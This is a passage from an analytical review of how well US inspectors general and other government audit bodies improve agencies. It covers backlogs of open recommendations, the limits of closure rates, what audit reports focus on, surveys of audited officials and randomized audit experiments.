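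Money is another reason. Paul argues that agencies can't afford to carry out every recommendation, so they favor those that match their own priorities. After the Defense inspector general's office published its first list of open recommendations in 2017, the department's leaders started with the ones that had dollar values attached, an official at the office said in Federal News Network's 2018 article *Pentagon IG highlights more than 1,500 open recommendations*. Leaders might therefore address a recommendation about spare-parts prices before one about safety.

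Sometimes an agency can't carry out a recommendation alone. HHS OIG marks the recommendations that involve legislation, such as its recommendation that Medicare and Medicaid officials find a way to make drug manufacturers correct inaccurate data. Other recommendations depend on new computer systems, and VA OIG can suspend its follow-up when a fix needs technology that the department doesn't have and there is no alternative.

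Leaders' inattention can also cause delay. By the end of September 2025, Defense managers had made no formal decision on two November 2024 evaluations of the Red Hill fuel storage facility in Hawaii, one of them about contaminated drinking water at a military base. Paul considers pressure from Congress a strong motivator but says that Congress has become less engaged. Consistent with this, Congress asked GAO's senior officials to testify 46 times in fiscal 2025, about half GAO's target, partly because committees held fewer hearings.

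A large backlog can build up even at an agency that eventually carries out every recommendation. If an office issues 600 recommendations a year and each takes two and a half years to carry out, about 1,500 will be open at any time. If the office asked only for fixes that take a year, about 600 would be open. The Defense Department resembles the first case. It did enough work to close more than 3,500 recommendations in the five years to 2022, but 1,425 were still open in March 2022 because new ones kept arriving.

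VA OIG deliberately works more like the second office. With rare exceptions, it makes recommendations that should take no more than a year to carry out, so that they don't languish or become outdated. In March 2019, a quarter of its open recommendations were over a year old, compared with 59% at Defense in September 2025. Veterans Affairs may have acted faster, but its inspector general had also asked for changes that took less time. Some problems take more than a year to fix, and an auditor who avoids long projects may leave them alone.

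### The 2019 disclosure law

The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019, known as the GAO-IG Act, requires each agency to list in its annual budget request every public recommendation from GAO or its inspector general that has been open for more than a year. For each one, the agency must give the status and either a timetable for carrying it out or a detailed reason for rejecting it. The agency must also explain any differences between its list and those of GAO and the inspector general. The Act doesn't require agencies to carry out any recommendation.

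POGO's *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* checked the budget documents of 19 major agencies for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. By 2022 only four complied fully: the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce, and the Social Security Administration. Ten met some of the requirements and five met none.

The Department of Health and Human Services came close with a 672-page report on more than 900 recommendations. It counted 454 inspector general recommendations as open, while HHS OIG counted 486 that had been open for more than a year. The department said the recommendations it left out concerned states or grantees, but POGO wanted an explanation for each one. The Social Security Administration explained its discrepancies in a 47-page report, naming two recommendations that it considered closed but its inspector general did not.

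The Defense Department was among the five that met none of the requirements, although its inspector general was publishing a detailed list every year. The public could look up which recommendations the department had not carried out, but not why.

POGO's results are several years old and measure only disclosure. Social Security complied fully in 2022, but in January 2025 its open recommendations still represented the $18.5 billion in potential savings cited in the Senate committee document. The Act makes it easier for Congress to question an agency about a particular delay, but that helps only if Congress does so.

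### What a closure rate measures

A closure rate looks like a simple way to compare agencies, but it depends heavily on what goes into it. On March 31, 2024, Defense had 1,340 open recommendations. Over the next 12 months, according to DoD OIG, the office issued 740 and closed 575, which left 1,505. These figures yield at least three rates:

- The office closed 78% as many recommendations as it issued (575 out of 740). This rate would rise if the office simply wrote fewer new ones.
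- It closed 21% of the recommendations it issued that year (156 out of 740). This understates what the department will eventually do, because many had been open for only a few months.
- It closed 28% of all the recommendations that were open at some point in the year (575 out of 2,080).

All three are correct, so a closure rate means very little without its definition. Even a well-defined rate counts every recommendation equally. Suppose the auditors of the hypothetical vaccine program make ten recommendations. Nine concern temperature logs, training records and forms. The tenth is to replace the 30 refrigerators that run too warm. Those refrigerators spoil 6,000 doses a year, and better paperwork would save another 150 by helping clinics notice mistakes.

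| | Closure rate | Doses saved, out of 6,150 |
|---|---|---|
| The department completes the nine paperwork recommendations | 90% | 150 (2%) |
| The department only replaces the refrigerators | 10% | 6,000 (98%) |

Ranked by closure rate, the first department looks nine times as good. It saves one fortieth as many doses.

Something similar happened with an HHS OIG report on food recalls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed with all 14 recommendations, and HHS OIG closed eight of them on a single day in August 2019. In one of the eight, HHS OIG had asked the FDA only to "consider the results of our review" when carrying out an existing initiative. By November 2021 HHS OIG had closed 13 of the 14, or 93%. The last, which it closed in May 2022, was to measure how long firms took to start a recall after the FDA learned of a potentially hazardous product, and to monitor the results. Until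 then, no one could tell from the high closure rate whether dangerous food was leaving the shelves any faster.

An agency can also clear its list of open recommendations by rejecting the harder ones. In another HHS OIG audit, officials agreed to meet a six-month deadline for decisions on audit findings at Head Start preschool programs for Native American children, and to review their own staffing. They rejected two other recommendations, including one to monitor the programs and visit them where feasible to make sure they had fixed the problems. HHS OIG closed all four on the same day in June 2018, two as implemented and two as unimplemented.

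If Congress or an agency head judged an inspector general's office by its closure rate, the office would have a reason to recommend easy changes. Managers would have no reason to object, since easy recommendations make them look good too. Paul notes that oversight bodies generally give credit only for full implementation. This strengthens the incentive, because an agency that has finished most of a difficult reform scores the same as one that has not started.

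No one knows how often offices give in to this temptation. The closest evidence is insiders' opinion about a related problem. In *The Watchdogs After Forty Years*, a POGO report written with the help of five former inspectors general, Tyler and Jones (2018) complain that reporting requirements lead many offices to chase "small-window" projects that improve their statistics, but they do not measure how common this is.

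A clear recommendation, such as "Replace these 30 refrigerators", might still take years to carry out. Paul finds that vague recommendations are hard to close, which is true when the two sides disagree about what would satisfy them. But the request that the FDA "consider" a review was vague and closed early, because almost any response would satisfy it. An office could reduce the incentive to write easy recommendations by identifying its most important recommendations when it publishes them and reporting their closure rate separately. The Defense inspector general did part of this in 2018, when it marked 25 of its 1,558 open recommendations as high priority.

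### GAO's rate as a comparison

GAO avoids some of these faults by measuring what share of the recommendations it made in a given year agencies have carried out after a fixed period. It can't raise this rate by issuing fewer new recommendations, and each year's recommendations get the same amount of time. The four-year rate was between 75% and 77% from fiscal 2020 to 2023, then fell to 70% in 2024. In 2025 GAO switched to five years, saying that agencies now need longer, and the rate rose to 77%. GAO's target is 80%.

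That seven-point rise doesn't show that agencies improved. If GAO counted back four years in 2024 and five in 2025, both figures cover the recommendations it made in fiscal 2020, and the rise comes from those that agencies completed in the additional year.

A fixed period also misses recommendations that agencies carry out late. In 2016 GAO recommended that the Department of Education set minimum opening hours for the call centers that serve student loan borrowers, because people on the West Coast had trouble getting through. The department did so in October 2024. That recommendation would have counted as not carried out in GAO's four-year rate.

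The 77% figure also appears in two other places, where it measures different things. A GAO official quoted in FedScoop's *GAO IDs up to $251 billion in cost savings across agencies* (2026) said that about 77% of GAO's recommendations on duplication and cost savings since 2011 had been implemented. Some of those recommendations were 15 years old and others only months old. At Health and Human Services, HHS OIG had closed 3,529 recommendations as implemented since fiscal 2017, and 1,051 were unimplemented in September 2026. The closed ones make up 77% of the combined total, which also mixes old and new recommendations. The matching percentages therefore don't show that agencies respond equally well to GAO and to inspectors general.

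### When the same finding comes back

A better test of closure is whether auditors find the same problem when they return. The Defense Department must estimate each year how much it pays in error. The inspector general's 2025 audit found the estimates unreliable for the 14th year in a row. For several programs, the department could not produce a complete list of payments to base the estimates on. The inspector general had first recommended fixing this in fiscal 2016.

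DoD OIG lists seven recommendations from the 2025 audit, all open. They are a small part of a backlog of more than a thousand, and they add nothing to its dollar total because they carry no questioned costs and no funds put to better use. Yet the department can't reliably say how much money it is losing.

Repeat findings can also disappear from the statistics. When VA OIG issues a new report that repeats recommendations the department has not yet carried out, its staff close the old recommendations and combine them with the new ones. This avoids duplicates, but it raises the number of closures and means that the age of an unresolved problem is counted from the new report.

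The share of problems that come back would be a more useful measure than the closure rate, provided auditors chose which ones to revisit in advance or at random. VA OIG went back to the Crisis Line because the department had been slow to act and new complaints had come in, and return visits made for such reasons will find more failures than average. Problems that auditors never revisit produce no repeat findings, even if they persist. The Defense audit avoids both difficulties because the law requires one every year.

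The second audit must also examine the same thing as the first, which HHS OIG's 2023 vaccine audit did not.

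## What inspectors general's reports are about

An agency that carries out every recommendation still fixes only the kinds of problem its auditors looked for. The best-known account of what they look for is Light's *Monitoring Government* (1993). Light interviewed former inspectors general and senior officials, studied the 1989 scandal at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and concluded that compliance monitoring dominated the offices' work. Critics still repeat that conclusion, although the largest study of the reports' contents did not test it.

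### Light's three routes to accountability

Light distinguishes three ways of holding government agencies accountable. In the compliance approach, overseers set rules, look for violations and impose penalties or corrections. In the performance approach, they set goals and reward officials who reach them. In the capacity approach, they make sure that agencies have the staff, equipment and systems to do the job, so that less goes wrong. In the invented vaccine program, these would mean, respectively, checking the clinics' temperature logs, rewarding clinics that vaccinate 90% of eligible children, and buying refrigerators that stay cold. Light's *An End to the War on Waste* (1993) urged the offices to take the capacity approach and attack waste at its source, starting with a modern financial management system.

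His performance route differs from a performance finding. An auditor who reports that only 55% of children have had their doses has made a performance finding, but the response could follow any of the three routes: enforcing the schedule of site visits, rewarding the better clinics, or hiring more nurses.

Light's interviews show how insiders saw the work, and his case study shows how one office behaved. They can't establish what share of findings concerned compliance, and they are now more than 30 years old. His explanation may hold up better than his description, because it concerns incentives that haven't changed much. It comes down to five premises:

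- Compliance work produces results quickly.
- The results are easy to count.
- The recommendations cost little.
- Politicians can claim credit for the results.
- Inspectors general choose their work partly with these rewards in mind.

If all five hold, an office will lean toward compliance even if nobody in it thinks compliance matters most.

The law itself may also be part of the cause. *Inspectors-General, Junkyard Dogs, or Man's Best Friend* (1986), by Mark Moore, a Harvard professor, and Margaret Jane Gates, a former deputy inspector general at the Department of Agriculture, was the first evaluation of the offices. It examined how imprecisely people define the ideas behind the mandate, such as waste, accountability and performance. It also treated the offices' objectives as competing, and considered what each mission implies for relations with program managers. An auditor who wants to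 make a clinic run better needs its manager to talk freely, but she may not if the same office could have her prosecuted. And if nobody has defined waste, a broken rule is the easiest thing to prove. So an office could drift toward compliance even if no politician rewarded it for doing so.

### How well the premises hold

Compliance auditors save time at the start because they already have a rule to check against, but their results can still come late. In March 2026, HHS OIG reported that a contractor had received over $4 million in overpayments in 2018 and 2019 from Medicare Advantage, the private-plan side of Medicare. *Oversight is good news for state capacity*, a commentary from the Niskanen Center think tank on how oversight could do more for agencies' performance, gives this example.

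The commentary also describes a performance finding that led to a simple fix. In 2014 VA OIG found that 27% of calls to a hotline for homeless veterans went straight to an answering machine, and that thousands of callers never received follow-up contacts or services. The department reportedly got rid of the machine and rearranged staff schedules to cover the busiest times. This remedy was no harder than a typical compliance fix, so the premise about speed holds only as a tendency.

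The usual tallies favor findings that have a dollar value, and not all of these are about compliance. Questioned costs come largely from compliance work, but "funds put to better use", the larger category over the past ten years, can include performance findings about cost. Light later dismissed the tallies as a "statistical body count". Drolc quotes that phrase in his doctoral dissertation, *Unelected Oversight* (2020), when explaining why he analyzed the reports themselves.

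The premise that compliance fixes cost less is most plausible when the alternative is building capacity. A health department can remind clinics to keep their logs with a memo, but it may not have the money to replace their refrigerators. The Niskanen Center complains that recommendations too often add procedures or prop up failed ways of working instead of addressing root causes. This fits Light's account, though the commentary supports it with examples rather than a count of such recommendations.

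Politicians seem to find individual wrongdoing useful. Drolc recounts that in 2011 Senator Tom Coburn asked the Social Security Administration's inspector general to investigate a man who received benefit checks while living as an "adult baby". The office cleared him. A more serious example is the scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals. GAO had reported problems with scheduling and waits in 2013, but the public heard little about them until a nurse went to the inspector general and auditors reported that hospitals were keeping unofficial waiting lists. The long waits were a performance problem, but they may have become a scandal because of the hidden lists, which were misconduct. Congress and the President then dropped the 14-day waiting goal that had encouraged the falsification and put more money into veterans' care, so politicians could claim credit for improving performance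 as well as for punishing misconduct.

Most reports give politicians little they can use, whatever their findings. Light told the American Journalism Review that they were "damn hard to read", and the magazine observed that journalists often seem to overlook them unless Congress holds hearings. A sum of money is easier to put in a press release than an explanation of why a program disappoints, so compliance work has some advantage.

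Another possible reason is a lack of expertise. In Government Executive's *Agency watchdogs need to be watched, critics say* (2003), Bob Stone, who had helped lead the Clinton administration's effort to "reinvent" government, said that inspectors general lack the expertise to second-guess the people who manage programs. Checking a clinic's log against a rule takes less knowledge of immunization than working out why families don't come. If Stone was right, changing the incentives would not be enough unless the offices also hired different people.

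### What 39,259 reports discuss

Drolc collected 39,259 reports that 49 offices published between 1994 and 2018, and sorted their contents with a topic model, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. "Dose", "clinic" and "refrigerator" might form one group, and "invoice", "contractor" and "payment" another. The researcher reads the words in each group and decides what topic they represent. The model also estimates what share of each report is about each topic. If a 10,000-word audit of a vaccine contract is 70% about vaccines and 30% about payments, Drolc's method assigns 7,000 words to vaccines and 3,000 to payments.

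He chose 130 topics after testing a random sample of 5,000 reports. He then discarded three that consisted of form language or scraps such as "www", and sorted the other 127 into 21 broader groups. Three of these groups accounted for around 60% of all the words: auditing and financial management, budget and spending, and performance management and accountability.

Drolc suggests that these subjects dominate because the offices can readily identify such issues and explain them to Congress, which is close to Light's own explanation. Two of the three groups are about money, which also seems to support Light, but a report's topic doesn't show what type of finding it contains. An audit that faults the clinics' temperature logs and one that faults their refrigerators would use many of the same words, so the model could easily assign them to the same topic. A report in the performance-management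 group may show that a program failed, or only that a manager filed the performance figures late. One in the budget group may question an undocumented expense, or show that a cheaper program would do just as well. The 60% figure could have been the same whether nearly every finding concerned compliance or hardly any did.

Word counts are also a rough measure of attention, because auditors use many words on background, methods and the agency's reply. The collection understates the offices' work on wrongdoing, because they did not post individual reports for some investigations that ended in prosecution. To test Light's claim, two people would have to read a random sample of the reports, classify each finding independently and compare their answers.

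Drolc's main question was how widely the offices spread their attention. He gave each office a yearly score on the Blau index,

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the year's words devoted to topic i. An office that wrote about only one topic would score 0, and one that divided its words evenly between two would score 0.5. The average across the 127 topics was 0.914, which is what an office would score by dividing its words equally among about 12 topics.

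He then compared these scores with the offices' budgets, staffing and leadership, using 623 yearly observations from 2000 to 2018. Offices with bigger budgets had somewhat broader agendas. A budget one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) went with an agenda 0.14 standard deviations broader across the 21 groups and 0.09 broader across the 127 topics. At a given budget, offices with more staff had narrower agendas across the 21 groups but showed no clear difference across the 127 topics. Budgets largely pay for staff, so the two effects are hard to separate, and their opposite signs are somewhat suspect. A broader agenda also doesn't necessarily mean better work because, as Drolc points out, an office covering more subjects might examine each of them less deeply.

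Drolc also examined whether offices without a permanent inspector general would stick to a few safe subjects. He found no relationship between vacancies and the breadth of subjects, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the budget's. Most vacancies in his data lasted no more than a year, and an acting official ran the office in the meantime. His result may not apply to the period since January 2025, when the President dismissed 17 inspectors general together. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), most of those posts had been vacant for over eight months by that November.

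Offices covered slightly more subjects when congressional hearings covered more, and when the President and Congress were further apart in their policy preferences. Each effect was about 0.06 standard deviations and did not last. This modestly supports the premise that inspectors general choose their work with politicians in mind, but it doesn't show that politicians steer them toward compliance. Direct requests from members of Congress don't explain much either. Drolc identified only 489 requested reports, about 1% of the total, though he thinks the true number is higher.

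Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, counted the audits that 54 offices completed and the investigations they closed between April 2005 and September 2015, but did not analyze their contents. Offices whose inspector general is appointed by the president produced more than those whose inspector general is appointed by the agency head. Drolc found no difference between the two groups in the range of subjects covered. Neither study shows whether the additional audits examined results or paperwork.

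### Programs that work

In *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) argue that inspectors general concentrate far more on what fails in government than on what works, because people mostly judge them by arrests, indictments and money. (Lang is New York State's inspector general.) Their evidence is CIGIE's annual report for fiscal 2023. Its summary of accomplishments features questioned costs, prosecutions, civil actions, bans on contractors and personnel actions, but no finding that a program works. None of CIGIE's seven annual awards is for such a finding.

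They argue that this is a problem because cutting a program that works is at least as wasteful as continuing to pay for one that doesn't. Legislators looking for cuts can't easily tell the two apart if the only independent reports they see are about failures.

But awards show what the offices celebrate, which may differ from what they write. A bias toward failure also doesn't imply a bias toward compliance, because an office could spend all its time on performance, find that every program fell short, and have no success to celebrate.

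Organizations that work with inspectors general have made Light's complaint more directly. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Forward-Looking Inspector General* (2017) describes a tradition in which inspectors general would approve of a program that complied with federal law even if it wasn't effective. At three meetings the Partnership held that summer, inspectors general, other federal auditors and congressional staff spent much of the discussion on moving past process to look at impact. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Oversight Matters* likewise encourages inspectors general to work on management and performance in addition to enforcement and compliance. This advice suggests that people close to the offices saw a gap in their attention to performance, but it doesn't show how large the gap was.

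Some offices do study program results. The Niskanen Center contrasts two evaluations and two audits that HHS OIG published in 2025. One evaluation found that most children on Medicaid did not receive timely follow-up care related to suicide. The other found that fewer than one in five Medicare enrollees with opioid use disorder received medication for it. One audit was about cybersecurity language required in contracts, and the other was about controls over the construction of sanitation facilities.

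The four reports in the commentary were chosen to illustrate a difference, so they can't show how common it is. HHS OIG's evaluators also do compliance work, including the 2012 vaccine evaluation. Not every inspector general has a separate evaluation unit, and these units are generally smaller than the audit units, as Light would expect.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction audited individual projects, but it also published "lessons learned" reports on whole areas of the US effort, such as the campaign against the drug trade. Its 2018 report on stabilization concluded that the US government had greatly overestimated its ability to build and reform Afghan institutions, which a compliance audit would be unlikely to find. The office oversaw a single effort involving several departments, so it had more reason than most inspectors general to ask whether the whole effort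 was succeeding.

In a rare favorable report, Chicago's inspector general audited the city's outreach to homeless people living in encampments in 2023. Critics had accused the city of neglecting the camps and of clearing them improperly. Auditors reviewed program records and cleaning schedules, interviewed residents and staff, and visited camps, sometimes unannounced, to check whether the city had posted the required notices. They found that the city did not permanently displace residents from public spaces, that it made reasonable efforts to protect their portable belongings, and that its rehousing events largely ensured that participants obtained and kept housing.

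The auditors answered a compliance question and a performance question in the same report. The housing finding covers only people who took part in the events, and there was no comparison group to show how many of them would have found housing anyway. But the finding gave the city council a reason to keep the program, which a report only on the posting of notices would not have done.

### Classifying one report's recommendations

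One can classify a recommendation by the kind of finding it addresses. In its March 2026 Medicare Advantage audit, HHS OIG recommended that the contractor refund the overpayments, which clearly addresses a compliance finding. The recommendations in the Postal Service inspector general's 2024 audit of election mail are harder to classify. The auditors found that election and political mail was on time at least 97% of the time over a four-month test period, a favorable performance finding, but they also made ten recommendations, which Eichenthal and colleagues list.

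| Recommendation | Type of finding it answers |
|---|---|
| Coordinate oversight and add monitoring controls | Compliance |
| Update the checklist that staff use when searching facilities for election mail | Compliance |
| Train all employees, keep proof of it and post the procedures | Compliance |
| Communicate the postmarking policy clearly | Compliance |
| Clarify the timeframes for one mail-clearing process and which elections require it | Compliance (borderline) |
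| Separate undeliverable election mail before sending it to a processing facility | Performance (borderline) |
| Give processing centers the procedures and resources to put election mail first | Performance (borderline) |
| Change the postmarking policy so that mail-in ballots receive a postmark | Performance |
| Plan for election mail at facilities affected by changes in local transportation | Performance |
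| Pause operational changes under the Postal Service's reform plan until after the election | Performance |

The split is five to five, but a different reader could count anywhere from four to seven as compliance because, for example, staff may not have broken a procedure that was unclear. The two recommendations on postmarks show the difference best. One would help staff follow the policy, while the other would change it, because a postal worker could follow the policy exactly and still leave a ballot without the postmark that some states require.

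Most of the ten recommendations would require little beyond staff time, as Light would predict. The pause is an exception, since managers would have to interrupt their own reforms. Only the request for resources clearly fits his capacity approach. None of the ten is to repair a machine or system that a test had shown to be faulty. Auditors could make a technical finding about postmarks by running test ballots through the sorting machines and counting how many came out without a postmark.

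## What inspectors and audited officials say in surveys and interviews

Audit reports show what the auditors looked for but not whether the agency ran better afterwards, so researchers have asked inspectors general and the officials they audit. Inspectors general know what they were trying to change, and the officials know what happened after the auditors left. Both groups' answers may be biased, because an inspector general's reputation and budget depend on seeming to have an effect, and a manager whom auditors have criticized may not want to admit that the criticism was right.

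### Inspectors general on their own work

*Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement*, the opening chapter of Johnson and Newcomer's book, describes a survey they ran in fall 2016. They wrote to at least five officials, including the inspector general, in each of the 73 offices that then existed, and asked what the offices do to fulfill their mission and what makes them succeed. Fifty-nine people answered, at most about 16% of those asked. Johnson and Newcomer analyzed only the responses from the 26 inspectors general, because they wanted comparable answers from people who deal directly with agency leaders and Congress.

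The 26 inspectors general who responded represent 36% of the 73 offices, so their answers could differ substantially from those of the whole group. Suppose 20 of the 26 had said that their work substantially improved their agency. That would be 77% of respondents, but the share across all 73 offices could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other 47 inspectors general agreed, to 92%, if all of them did. Those with a success to report may also be the most likely to respond.

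Johnson and Newcomer had already studied six offices in depth through interviews in 2014. The president had appointed three of the inspectors general, and agency heads or boards had appointed the other three. The smallest office had fewer than 25 employees and the largest several hundred. Six cases can't show how often inspectors general make a difference, but they are better than a questionnaire at showing how inspectors general and agencies work together. Johnson and Newcomer report that inspectors general and the people they deal with often disagree about what independence, accountability and engagement with managers should mean in practice. If so, an inspector general may sincerely describe a relationship as constructive while the agency head sees it as interference.

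Admissions of weakness are probably more reliable than claims of success, because the speaker has less to gain from them. The Partnership for Public Service's 2017 meetings therefore deserve some weight, since inspectors general themselves joined the discussion of how to move beyond a focus on process.

### What federal employees say

There is little US evidence from audited officials, and the best of it comes from employees in general, most of whom may never have dealt with an auditor. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which monitors the federal personnel system, surveyed 71,970 permanent full-time employees, and 42,020 (58%) answered. Drolc used the answers to examine whether employees who know about their inspector general notice more wrongdoing.

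He combined three questions into a score from 0 to 10: whether the agency had taught employees what the inspector general's office is for, how well they understood its role when someone reports wrongdoing, and whether they believed the office would carefully consider a report from them. The average score was 3.4. The Veterans Health Administration had one of the lowest averages, four years before the scandal over its hidden waiting lists.

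About 10% of employees said they had personally observed wrongdoing in the previous year. The survey defined wrongdoing to include safety dangers, fraud and waste. Drolc estimated that a score one standard deviation above the average (about 2.2 points) raised the probability of saying so by 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 10.5%, after controlling for seniority, education, opinion of the agency and other factors. Employees with more trust that the inspector general would take a report seriously were 4 percentage points more likely to say they had seen wrongdoing. Trust in GAO made no difference, and trust in Congress was associated with slightly less observed wrongdoing.

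Drolc's explanation is that employees who know about the inspector general learn what to look for and think it is worth looking. If he is right, the offices help to uncover problems even where they have no audit under way. But noticing wrongdoing could also lead employees to learn about the inspector general, since someone who sees a colleague taking bribes has a reason to find out what the office does. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

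The result is also based on what employees said they saw, and does not show that they reported it to anyone or that they were right. It also provides little evidence about performance. Employees could mention waste from a badly managed program, but Drolc notes that his measures don't capture poor performance as such. A nurse in an honest, frugal vaccine program that fails to reach most children might have had nothing to mention.

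### Officials audited by national audit offices

European researchers have surveyed officials who had been through an audit by a national audit office. Unlike inspectors general, these offices stand outside the agencies, cover the whole government, and report to parliament rather than to an agency head. Their closest US counterpart is GAO. Officials may find an inspector general's auditors better informed about the agency but riskier to talk to, because their colleagues include criminal investigators. Neither kind of office can enforce its recommendations. *Resistance to Control* (Reichborn-Kjennerud 2015) reports that Norway's audit office gets its informal power from parliament, which can impose sanctions.

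Raudla, Taro and two colleagues surveyed Estonian officials who had experienced performance audits between 2005 and 2012. *The Attribution Problem in Performance Measurement in the Public Sector* (Taro, 2016) summarizes that survey. Reichborn-Kjennerud surveyed Norwegian officials and published the main results in *Political accountability and performance audit* (2013). A later article with Johnsen, *Performance Audits and Supreme Audit Institutions Impact on Public Administration*, used survey data to examine whether Norwegian organizations made changes. *Supreme Audit Institutions in a High-impact Context* (Johnsen, Reichborn-Kjennerud and colleagues, 2019) added data from Denmark, Finland and Sweden to the Norwegian data. For *Impact of performance audit on the Administration* (2017), Desmedt, Morin and colleagues surveyed Belgian federal officials using a questionnaire Morin had developed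 in Canada.

| Survey | Asked | Answered | Was the audit useful? | Did it bring change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | – | – | 40% said yes | 21% said yes |
| Norway | 471 | 353 (75%) | A majority said yes | Organizations tended to make changes |
| Four Nordic countries | 1,202 | 643 (53%) | Average 3.3 out of 5 | Average 3.2 out of 5 |
| Belgium | 148 | 47 (32%) | Average 4.0 out of 7 | Average 3.2 out of 7 for overall impact on management |

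The scales start at 1, so the midpoint is 3 on the Nordic scale and 4 on the Belgian one. The Nordic averages are slightly above the midpoint. Belgian officials rated usefulness at the midpoint and overall impact below it. The Nordic survey reuses most of the Norwegian answers, so the two rows aren't independent.

### Useful without being used

In Estonia, nearly twice as many officials said an audit was useful as said it changed anything. These answers are compatible because a clinic manager, for example, may be glad to learn which refrigerators run warm but have no money to replace them.

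The Belgian answers follow the same pattern in more detail. On average, officials gave the audit reports 4.7 out of 7 for stimulating reflection and the audits 4.4 for confirming that change was needed. The averages for action were lower, at 3.3 for streamlining operations and 3.0 or less for reorganizing the agency or reforming a program. Desmedt and colleagues call effects on thinking conceptual and effects on action instrumental. A conceptual effect may lead to action years later, but officials who report one are not necessarily reporting an improvement.

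Belgian officials also said that the prospect of an audit affected their behavior. They rated this effect at 4.1 for putting controls in place, 3.9 for obeying laws and regulations, and 3.2 for eliminating waste. This is some evidence that audits have a deterrent effect, which counts of findings don't measure. With only 47 respondents, though, the differences between the three ratings are uncertain. Officials saw little of the harm that critics of auditing predict, rating both organizational paralysis and excessive controls at 1.5 or below. Their most common complaint was the extra work, which they rated at 3.5.

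The Nordic researchers came closest to asking what would have happened without the audit. They asked officials how strongly they agreed that their organization favored the auditors' suggestions and would have made the changes anyway. The average was 3.3 out of 5, about the same as the average for the amount of change. If these answers are accurate, a good part of the reported change would have happened without the audit. But officials may prefer to take credit for an auditor's idea, and an audit can speed up a plan that has stalled. Norwegian officials whose organizations already had such plans did report more change after an audit. Taro points out that audit offices' own feedback questionnaires can't distinguish the effect of an audit from that of the government's own plans or of lobbying.

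Older studies point to a similar conclusion. Van Loocke and Put, who both worked at the Belgian audit court, reviewed 14 empirical studies of performance audits published between 1980 and 2008. According to Johnsen and colleagues' summary, the review found that performance audits have an impact, but it may be modest. At least a third of the studies measured impact only by the share of recommendations that agencies carried out. This measure shares the faults of closure rates in the United States. It also leaves out problems that managers fix during the audit, because the auditors then have nothing to recommend. It can also overstate impact. *Boost the Impact of Your Performance Audits*, published in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, warns that the rates tend to rest on agencies' self-assessments and may be inflated.

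### What goes with a favorable opinion

Norwegian officials were more likely to find an audit useful if they agreed with the auditors' criteria, had some influence on the process and thought well of the report. In Estonia it helped if the auditors were willing to discuss their work and made specific recommendations. Belgian officials also said open communication increased the audits' impact. Across the Nordic countries, officials rated audits as more useful when they thought the report was of high quality and the audit office was legitimate, and less useful when they found the audit rigid.

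Some of these results are close to circular. The Nordic measure of legitimacy includes agreement that the office's audits contribute to improvements, so people who score high on it can be expected to call an audit useful too. The researchers' model explains 65% of the variation in usefulness, mostly through opinions of this kind, while the corresponding model for reported change explains only 14%. Officials who found an audit more of a strain also tended to report more change, but the measure of strain includes new controls that followed the audit, which are themselves a change.

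An audit office could raise its usefulness ratings by choosing criteria that managers already accept, but its audits might then leave out questions that managers would rather avoid.

In the Nordic survey, officials classified 42% of the performance audits in the main sample as mostly about compliance, 40% as about results and 18% as about activities, so the term "performance audit" is as broad there as in the United States. After allowing for other factors, the survey showed no clear difference in how useful officials found the types of audit, although the researchers had expected audits of results to rate higher. Officials reported less change after audits of results than after compliance audits, by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is weak support for Light's view that compliance work gets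 quicker results. Another possible explanation is that the changes recommended in audits of results are harder to make and take longer to show.

### Whose opinions the surveys record

Officials' opinions of audits vary with their position. Of the 217 Norwegian respondents in Reichborn-Kjennerud's analysis who worked in ministries or agencies, 49% considered the audit reports to be of good quality to a large or very large extent. The odds of a favorable opinion were 3.7 times as high in agencies as in ministries. Top executives were more critical than middle managers, although only about 24 top executives took part.

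Reichborn-Kjennerud suggests that ministries and top executives are more critical than agencies because they take the blame. Agencies have less to lose, and criticism of their field may bring them more money from the ministry. Favorable opinions from agency staff may therefore partly reflect what they expect to gain from the audit. Officials who had been through three or more audits were also more critical than those who had been through one. They may have been tired of auditors, or the auditors may have kept coming back because the organization was badly run.

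Agencies also influenced who answered. In Belgium, 18 of the 44 audited organizations declined to take part or did not reply, and the heads of the others chose which officials to name for the survey. The 47 officials who completed the questionnaire came from 18 organizations and together had experience of 24 of the 49 audits published between 2005 and 2010. They answered in 2014. By then, some of their colleagues had left and memories had faded. The invitation did not mention that one of the researchers worked for the audit court. If officials had known this, they might have been more polite or might not have answered.

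The Nordic response rates ranged from 91% in Denmark to 15% in Finland. The averages come from only the 167 people who answered every question used in the analysis. Finns make up 38% of this group, the largest share of any country, but just 10% of all respondents, because the Finnish questionnaire accepted only complete answers. Finnish officials were the least likely to say that audits led to improvement, so the Nordic average for improvement, 3.1 out of 5, might have been higher if the other countries' answers had been as complete.

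## Experiments and natural experiments on government audits

When researchers choose at random which places get an audit, they can measure what would have happened without one, which officials answering a survey can only guess. No published study appears to have done this with US inspectors general, who choose most of their work themselves or take it on because Congress requires it. The strongest causal evidence therefore comes from audit bodies in Indonesia, Brazil, Chile, Pakistan and India.

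### Audits and stolen money

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villagers heard before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

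Olken did not rely on the auditors to measure theft. His engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts:

missing share ≈ ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated actual spending)

The missing share averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual small chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages certain to be audited, just under a third lower. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on which spending was counted and how the analysis adjusted for differences between areas. The lowest estimate could be due to chance.

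The engineers visited before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. So the improvement came from villages expecting an audit, not from anything the auditors told them to fix.

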